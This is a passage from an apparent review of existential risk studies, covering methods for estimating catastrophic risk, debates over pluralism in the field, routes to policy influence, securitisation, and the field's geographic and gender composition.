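No country has used a nuclear weapon in war for about 80 years. If the chance of nuclear use were 1% a year, the probability of such a long gap would be 0.99^80, or 45%. If it were 0.1% a year, the probability would be 92%. The record is only about twice as likely at the lower rate, so it is weak evidence for choosing between them. But over the next century, the two rates imply a 63% and a 10% chance of nuclear use.

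In 2020 Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods that researchers use to quantify existential hazards. Each of the main methods has a serious weakness:

| Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Extrapolating from past events | New technologies have little or no record, and nobody survives an extinction to record it |
| Simulating the catastrophe | The result depends on uncertain inputs, such as how much soot rises and how governments react |
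| Fault trees, which break a disaster into steps and combine their probabilities | They leave out routes that nobody thought of, and errors multiply |
| One expert's judgement | Others can't easily check it or separate it from the expert's assumptions |
| Surveys and structured discussion among experts | Participants may share the same blind spots, and worried people may be more likely to take part |
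| Prediction markets | Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out |

Errors in a fault tree can compound. If a disaster requires five steps and the probability estimate for each is off by a factor of two in the same direction, the final estimate is off by a factor of 32.

Estimates produced in such different ways are hard to put on one scale, and Cremer and Kemp ask how the field can compare risks that come with different amounts of evidence. Using several methods for the same risk is a sensible precaution. If the resulting estimates differ by a factor of 100, that difference is probably more informative than any single estimate.

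### Currie's well-adapted science

In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), the philosopher Adrian Currie argues that no single set of scientific habits is good for every subject. A science is "well-adapted" when its standards, incentives and expectations suit the difficulties of its subject. Existential risks are largely unprecedented, complex and improbable, and Currie thinks contemporary science is too conservative to study them well.

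Currie distinguishes two ways to look for an answer. In a cold search, researchers work carefully through ideas close to those they already believe. In a hot search, which he calls creative, they jump to distant ones. For example, someone who sees 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next. If that turned out to be wrong, a cold searcher would try similar patterns, while a hot searcher would be quicker to try a strange rule.

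A research community can be creative even when its individual members are not, because cautious researchers who start from very different assumptions will together explore a wide range of ideas. This matters for funding, because it means that the field doesn't have to be full of mavericks.

Currie draws on models where scientists choose between two levers on a gambling machine without knowing which one pays better. Suppose the better lever pays out 60% of the time, and scientists give up on it if their first three pulls fail. If everyone relies on the same three pulls, the whole field has a 6.4% chance (0.4^3) of dropping the better lever. If two teams test it separately and don't share early results, the chance that both drop it is 0.4%. The drawback is that some teams will spend longer on the worse lever.

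But the comparison with existential risk is imperfect, because scientists in the model see whether each pull pays out, while someone who works to prevent a catastrophe may never learn whether the work made any difference. A varied field could therefore keep its bad ideas as well as its good ones. Currie offers a research programme rather than specific reforms, and he notes that his definition doesn't clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

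### One framework or several

A shared framework would have advantages. If one team estimates the probability of extinction and another lists weaknesses in the food system, nobody can combine their results or decide which problem to fund first. Common terms also make it easier for new researchers to build on earlier work and for officials to use it.

A field can share a framework without using only one method. Doctors largely agree on what counts as a heart attack, but they study them with laboratory work, clinical trials and population records. Existential risk researchers could likewise agree to report expected deaths or the chance of collapse, whatever methods they use. But they disagree about which outcomes matter, and data can't settle that disagreement. Someone who counts permanent technological stagnation as an existential catastrophe needs a different measure from someone who counts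 only deaths.

In August 2023, 18 researchers argued for variety in the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. They had attended a workshop that CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute held that May. Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford coordinated the statement and was its main author. Beard, Maas and Thorstad also signed it, though not every signatory endorsed every point.

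They want the field to use more methods and to draw on neglected disciplines such as anthropology, political science and peace studies. They also want the community as a whole to decide which approaches get support, instead of a few funders. They give four reasons:

- The evidence is too sparse to justify betting everything on one approach. Here they cite *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* on how much of the field's reasoning relies on new ideas and contested assumptions.
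- Disagreement can lead to ideas that nobody would have had alone.
- Reducing risk often takes political action, and a varied field can build broader coalitions.
- Nobody knows which ethical theory is right.

The signatories accept that pluralism will take time and money, cause more conflict and make it harder for the field to agree quickly on priorities. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) also published a statement supporting a pluralistic field.

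### The argument on the Forum

Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, where several commenters were unimpressed. One said they were "allergic to applause-lighting pluralism", meaning praise for a value that everyone already approves of. This commenter wanted a list of which neglected topics deserve another look and which should stay neglected.

Futerman agreed that the vagueness was a weakness, but said that a statement for people with such different views had to be vague. He then said he would like to see researchers make more use of vulnerability and exposure, map how disasters cascade to find the best places to intervene, or study how to limit the power of the organisations that create the most risk. He also suggested that the field might have considered pausing advanced AI much earlier if researchers on AI and geoengineering had talked to each other more. These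 examples are a much better argument for pluralism than the statement, and it's a pity they are in the comments.

Another critic argued that "differences are a strength" is too broad, because the signatories don't want every kind of difference, and asked for a rule for deciding which kinds to include. Futerman replied that the limits are hard to set and that the community would have to negotiate them, but that this is no reason to abandon the idea. He is right that a principle can be useful even if its limits are unclear, but a funder with 50 applications still needs some way to turn most of them down.

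The worry about lower standards was mostly about hiring. The same critic feared that the statement would justify choosing people for reasons other than merit. Another commenter noted that selecting for more qualities means doing less well on each. Futerman answered that the statement didn't necessarily call for such hiring, and that much of the pluralism he had in mind concerned methods and assumptions. He thought people who judge "merit" from within one approach will undervalue the others. He also suggested a lottery among all research proposals that pass a quality bar, which would give funders less control over which ones they fund.

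People also disagreed about peer review. One critic thought it was a poor guide to truth and preferred reports reviewed by paid experts, at least those from some organisations. Futerman said that the signatories themselves disagreed about it and wanted the field to discuss what it is good for.

A commenter who discussed CSER's internal debates warned that some unorthodox groups are much louder than others, so a field that welcomes dissent can hear mainly from its most confident dissenters. Futerman conceded that this would be hard to avoid and hoped that spreading control over funding more widely would help.

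A funder could use Futerman's lottery to test the case for pluralism. It could give half its money to proposals chosen by lottery and half to those its usual panel prefers. Ten years later, it could ask outside reviewers which half had produced more measures that governments or other researchers adopted. If the panel's choices did clearly better, the case for taking decisions away from funders would be much weaker.

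Smaller disasters could help settle the dispute between hazard specialists and systems researchers. Before the next major drought or grain export ban, both groups could predict how far prices will rise and which countries will go hungry. If the systems researchers' predictions were no better, it would be hard to see what the extra complexity of their methods adds. Even clearly better predictions would leave some room for argument, because the signatories disagree about whether lessons from smaller catastrophes hold for existential ones.

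## How the field seeks influence, who belongs to it and how it communicates

*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* asks how the field "can or should" try to have an effect. Even accurate research prevents harm only if people act on it, just as a famine forecast saves lives only if someone stores food. How the field should seek influence is harder to answer than how it can, because bad advice does more damage when people follow it. Researchers can try to reach governments, the people who develop dangerous technologies, or the general public.

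### Advising governments

In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires national disaster planners to assess risks that could destroy critical infrastructure or seriously harm human civilisation. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies, though Sundaram and Mani say it is unclear how lawmakers chose them. The Act led the research organisation RAND to produce an assessment of such risks in 2024.

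But assessments and plans make people safer only if someone acts on them. It is also hard to tell how much existential risk researchers influenced the Act, because the COVID-19 pandemic had just given legislators their own strong reason to think about disasters.

Elsewhere, many governments still leave these risks out of their national assessments. Jehn and colleagues discuss work by Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who say one reason is that the usual charts hide differences in scale. If the top category starts at 1,000 deaths, a flood that kills 2,000 people gets the same severity score as a war that kills 2 billion. Most agencies also deal with only one hazard each, so there may be no agency responsible for a weakness that makes several hazards worse.

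The United Nations' disaster risk office and the International Science Council commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review as background for their work on hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. The UN's 2024 Pact for the Future mentions existential risks, but Jehn and colleagues say much of the pact is still at the planning stage. Older agreements have gaps too. The treaty that bans biological weapons, for example, has no system for checking whether countries comply.

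Asteroid defence is the best example of international preparation. Planners ran exercises with imaginary asteroids and found that countries coordinated poorly. A UN committee's recommendations in 2013 led to two new networks, one for warnings and one for planning space missions. In late 2024 astronomers found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that seemed to have more than a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The warning network shared information with governments and helped increase observations, which had ruled out an impact by April 2025.

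Asteroids are an easy case, though, because more observations can settle whether one will hit Earth, and governments can prepare without giving up weapons or profitable industries.

CSER has tried to teach researchers how to advise governments. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in Global Risk*, by Rios-Rojas, Richards and colleagues, is a practical guide based on interviews, a workshop and six case studies. The advice comes from CSER's own researchers, so it is better evidence of what they tried than of what worked. CSER also set up a network of academics and policymakers, though its *Building a Science-Policy Interface for tackling the Global Governance* describes such a network as "one tool among many".

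### Working with technologists

Governments can control a technology most easily early on, when people know least about its effects. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, is one reason to work with scientists directly. Sundaram (2023) argues in *Existential Risk and Science Governance* that the field pays too much attention to control from above and too little to the habits and rules that scientists develop among themselves.

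Her main example comes from the 1970s, when biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Before anyone had been harmed, the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to hold off on certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows, they all did. In 1975 the researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety measures that matched the estimated risk of each experiment. Much of the later regulation in the United States followed their recommendations.

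The meeting had obvious flaws. About 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Critics have also asked whether the scientists were mainly trying to avoid stricter rules from outside.

AI researchers have followed the biologists' example. In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on these risks, held a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 principles for AI. From 2020 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, required authors to discuss the ethics and social consequences of their work. As Sundaram notes, some authors doubt that lists of principles are enough.

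Sundaram also finds self-governance in community biology laboratories, where amateurs can do experiments. These laboratories have a reputation as a "wild west", but many have codes of ethics, and some interview prospective members or make people work in pairs. She would like universities to teach science students about existential risk, but she acknowledges that a doctoral student who worries about a project usually depends on the supervisor who runs it.

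Bostrom takes a much more pessimistic view in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His possible remedies include much stronger global governance and surveillance, though he concedes these may not be desirable overall.

Self-governance would be a weak safeguard against a black ball. If 1,000 laboratories could each cause a catastrophe, and each had a 99.9% chance of following the rules, there would still be a 63% chance that at least one would break them. Good habits can prevent many accidents, but a danger like this also requires someone to enforce the rules.

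### Talking to the public

Jehn and colleagues take the campaign against nuclear weapons as a precedent for public engagement. Many people had never heard of nuclear winter and were very worried when they learned about it, which gave disarmament campaigners an opportunity. Jehn and colleagues think people might react similarly to other risks.

That may be optimistic. People already knew about the bomb, and the demand for fewer warheads was easy to understand. It is harder to say what a worried citizen should demand about a fragile food system. Trippenbach and colleagues give another reason for doubt when they argue that talk of extinction from AI has failed to produce lasting mobilisation. Sundaram suggests learning from disaster communication how to write messages that lead people to act instead of making them feel hopeless.

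The most important audience depends on the risk. Only governments can cut nuclear arsenals, but biologists can abandon a dangerous experiment before any official has heard of it. Public pressure mostly works by influencing one of these two groups.

### Survival as a security matter

Warning that everyone might die also gives governments a reason to claim emergency powers. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed treating the survival of humankind as a matter of security. He used securitisation theory, which studies how presenting something as a threat to survival can justify exceptional measures.

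Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit Sears with making explicit what others had only assumed, but they think his proposal could concentrate power. Someone has to decide what counts as protecting humanity, and people have used the words "humanity" and "civilisation" to exclude others before. They also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as an army at the border, is direct and urgent. A risk is only the possibility of future harm, so it could justify security measures almost anywhere and for any length of time. They fear that "existential security" would in practice be carried out by "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy, and see Bostrom's discussion of global surveillance as a sign of where this could lead.

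The best reply is that the alternative, treating these dangers as matters of national security, may be worse. Governments already treat many of them this way, and Sears argues that doing so could make the dangers to humanity greater. Under nuclear deterrence, for example, each country protects itself by threatening a war that might destroy everyone. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, would replace deterrence with "common security", in which rivals seek safety together, and thinks existential security probably requires abolishing nuclear weapons. This would take power away from the strongest states. Sears's dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987–2023)*, is about why states have repeatedly failed to take extraordinary action for humanity's survival.

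This reply works well for nuclear weapons but less well for a technology that small groups could misuse, because protection then means watching a lot of people. Lewis-Jones also accepts that existential security can succeed only if states see it as in their national interest, which would leave it to the institutions that Hobson and Corry distrust. A sensible precaution is to ask the questions listed in *Climate Change and Global Security*: how much security, from which threats, by what means, at what cost and in what time frame. These questions have clear answers for a treaty to dismantle warheads, but not for an open-ended programme to monitor every laboratory.

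### Who writes the research

It matters who advises others about everyone's survival. Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic count of the field's publications. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" and found 3,437 documents.

They then used software to group the documents into clusters by their references. Two papers counted as similar if they cited the same works, and a shared reference counted for less if many other papers cited it too. For example, two papers that cite the same obscure study of seaweed farming are more likely to be about the same thing than two that both cite *The Precipice*. Roughly half of the documents had too little overlap with the rest to be included, and the researchers removed clusters that most of them thought irrelevant, such as those about risks to a single patient.

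The remaining 1,105 documents fall into ten clusters. Four are about particular dangers or technologies: AI, pandemics, climate change and new biotechnologies. A fifth is about food security after a global catastrophe. The other five cover the field's foundations, transhumanism, and how people reason about risks, manage them and govern them.

Publications have grown steeply since 2010, except in 2020, when only the pandemics cluster grew. AI usually accounts for around a quarter of each year's publications. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, partly because researchers were studying it long before anyone used the field's terms. This gap could make it harder for the field to talk to diplomats. Boyd and Wilson found that 69% of the mentions of existential hazards in the UN's digital library were about nuclear war.

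Authors in the United States and Britain wrote about 60% of the publications. Sundaram and Mani ran a separate search of Scopus, another database, for English-language work and found a similar pattern:

| Where the authors work | Share of publications |
|---|---|
| United States and United Kingdom | 64.8% |
| Other European countries | 38.8% |
| Southern and Southeast Asia | 3.6% |
| South America | 3.4% |
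| Africa | 1.1% |

(The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because a paper with authors in several regions counts once for each.)

Sundaram and Mani also say that no institution in Asia or Africa explicitly focuses on these risks. This claim is too strong, because their own appendix lists centres at Kyoto University and Peking University among those mainly dedicated to such risks. They mention one recent attempt to broaden the field, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a think tank that focuses on Latin American perspectives.

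About 75% of the authors in Jehn and colleagues' review are men. The share is around 85% in the food security cluster, while pandemics and biotechnology come close to an even split. None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman.

The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. If a quarter of authors are women, a random group of ten would include no women about 6% of the time. Many of the ten prolific authors work on food security, and ten authors drawn at random from that cluster would all be men about 20% of the time. The prolific authors also aren't a random group, because a small circle of people writes most of the papers in that cluster.

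Jehn and colleagues used software that guesses gender from first names. It can be wrong about individuals and has no category for people who are neither men nor women. They consider this acceptable because they report only totals, but the totals could still be off if the software is less accurate for names from some countries. A broader limitation is that the review covers only work that uses the field's own terms, so a climate scientist who models nuclear winter without mentioning "existential risk" probably won't appear in it.

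Sundaram and Kemp are among the review's nine authors, and Kemp had already criticised the field's lack of diversity in *Democratising Risk*. The recommendations come from people who already had a view on the subject, but this doesn't make the counts wrong, and the data and code are public.

### Three arguments for diversity

*Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* asks how greater diversity can help the field. People give at least three answers, and the counts support some of them much better than others.

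One argument is that a more varied group will know more, for example about volcanoes. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from a supervolcano this century at 1 in 10,000. Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani argued in 2022 that the chance of an eruption large enough to threaten civilisation could be as high as 1 in 6. The two figures measure different things, since civilisation could survive such an eruption, but the second is a much stronger reason to spend money on volcanic risk. Mani and other colleagues also showed that a smaller eruption could have global effects if it happened near major shipping lanes or undersea cables.

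Expertise in volcanoes helped here, and a count of gender and nationality doesn't measure that. Women and men trained in the same department may make the same mistakes. Testing this argument would require comparing the work of more and less varied teams. The gaps between clusters are better evidence, because they show which subjects the field neglects. Ecosystem collapse, for instance, gets surprisingly little attention.

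Another argument is that fairness requires giving people outside a few rich countries a chance to do this work, which is difficult for them to start when most of the institutions and conferences are in Britain and the United States. The counts support this argument best because they measure who gets to take part, but they don't explain the differences. Jehn and colleagues suggest several causes, including biased professional networks and the field's roots in philosophy and male-dominated sciences. They recommend mentoring, regional research centres and funding for researchers in other countries.

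Beard's *Afterword* (2023), the closing chapter of *The Era of Global Risk*, connects these two arguments by describing inclusion as a matter of safety and resilience as well as justice. That seems plausible, though excluding people from the field would be unfair even if including them made no difference to its conclusions.

The third argument is about legitimacy. Cremer and Kemp think that a small group shouldn't build its own values into advice that could affect everybody. The counts give this some support, since researchers in a field with so few African authors can't easily claim to speak for humanity. But researchers aren't elected representatives. A philosopher from Lagos might be as committed to total utilitarianism as one from Oxford, and hiring her wouldn't give other Nigerians any more say. *Democratising Risk* rightly treats diversifying the field and democratising its policy recommendations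 as separate reforms. Democratising the recommendations would need something like citizens' assemblies, whatever the researchers' backgrounds.

Spreading the work across more countries would also help governments. Jehn and colleagues point out that many of them have no direct access to experts on these risks, because so many of the experts live in two countries.

### Where the field publishes

The last of the seven questions is how the field can reflect on these issues and communicate about them as it grows. Researchers currently have no common place to do this, since no journal covers the whole subject. *Futures* is a possible candidate, though its papers are concentrated in the foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* mostly serves people who write about AI.

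A lot of work never reaches a journal. Sundaram and Mani say that researchers often share it on the Effective Altruism Forum or as Google Documents. Technical work on AI safety often appears on the AI Alignment Forum. Sharing work this way is quick, and anyone can reply. Futerman gave his best examples of pluralism only after critics on the Effective Altruism Forum challenged the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*. But outsiders rarely find such discussions, and academic databases leave them out. The figures for gender and geography therefore describe the field's academic authors better than its whole community.

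The field also lost one of its main centres in 2024, when Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, closed. About a year earlier, the institute and CSER had hosted the workshop behind the statement. Many of the most prolific authors worked at the institute, CSER, GCRI or the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe.

Jehn and colleagues want more conferences, especially outside Britain and the United States, and perhaps a journal that is free for authors and readers. They also suggest a dedicated section in a preprint archive and regular assessments like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They admit that the field may be too small for its own journal, and that publishing in other fields' journals could build more connections.

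An easier option is to hold more conferences and publish their papers in special issues of different journals. Many papers from the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk went into a special issue of *Futures*, as Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*. More of these would give researchers places to meet without cutting them off from other subjects. This wouldn't help with the forum posts, though, unless people had a reason to turn them into papers.

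Jehn and colleagues also recommend that researchers use the term "global catastrophic risk" for the field, because "existential risk" can mean a danger to a single company or patient. The change would make the research easier to find, but it would also play down the distinction Bostrom and Ord care about most, between existential catastrophes and other global catastrophes.

In *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk*, Beard, Cooke and colleagues (2023) ran a group exercise on possible futures for the field and used it to discuss what the community wants to achieve and how to tell whether it is making progress.

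### How others have used the paper

Jehn and colleagues cite *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies* in three places. They say it builds on criticism of the field's methods for estimating risk and sets out seven issues that researchers must resolve for the field to achieve its potential. They note that the main organisations are mostly still the ones the paper highlighted in 2022. They also cite it on the consequences of concentrating research in so few places.

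They treat the paper as both an agenda for the field and a description of it. Their wording makes the agenda sound firmer than it was, because Sundaram, Maas and Beard posed open questions and expected people to keep disagreeing about them.

This is modest evidence of the paper's influence, because Sundaram worked on both. So is Sundaram and Mani's review, which cites the later book chapter as an example of the field examining itself. The *Statement on Pluralism* also cites the paper, but Beard and Maas signed it. A citation from a disaster planner with no connection to CSER would be stronger evidence that the questions have spread.
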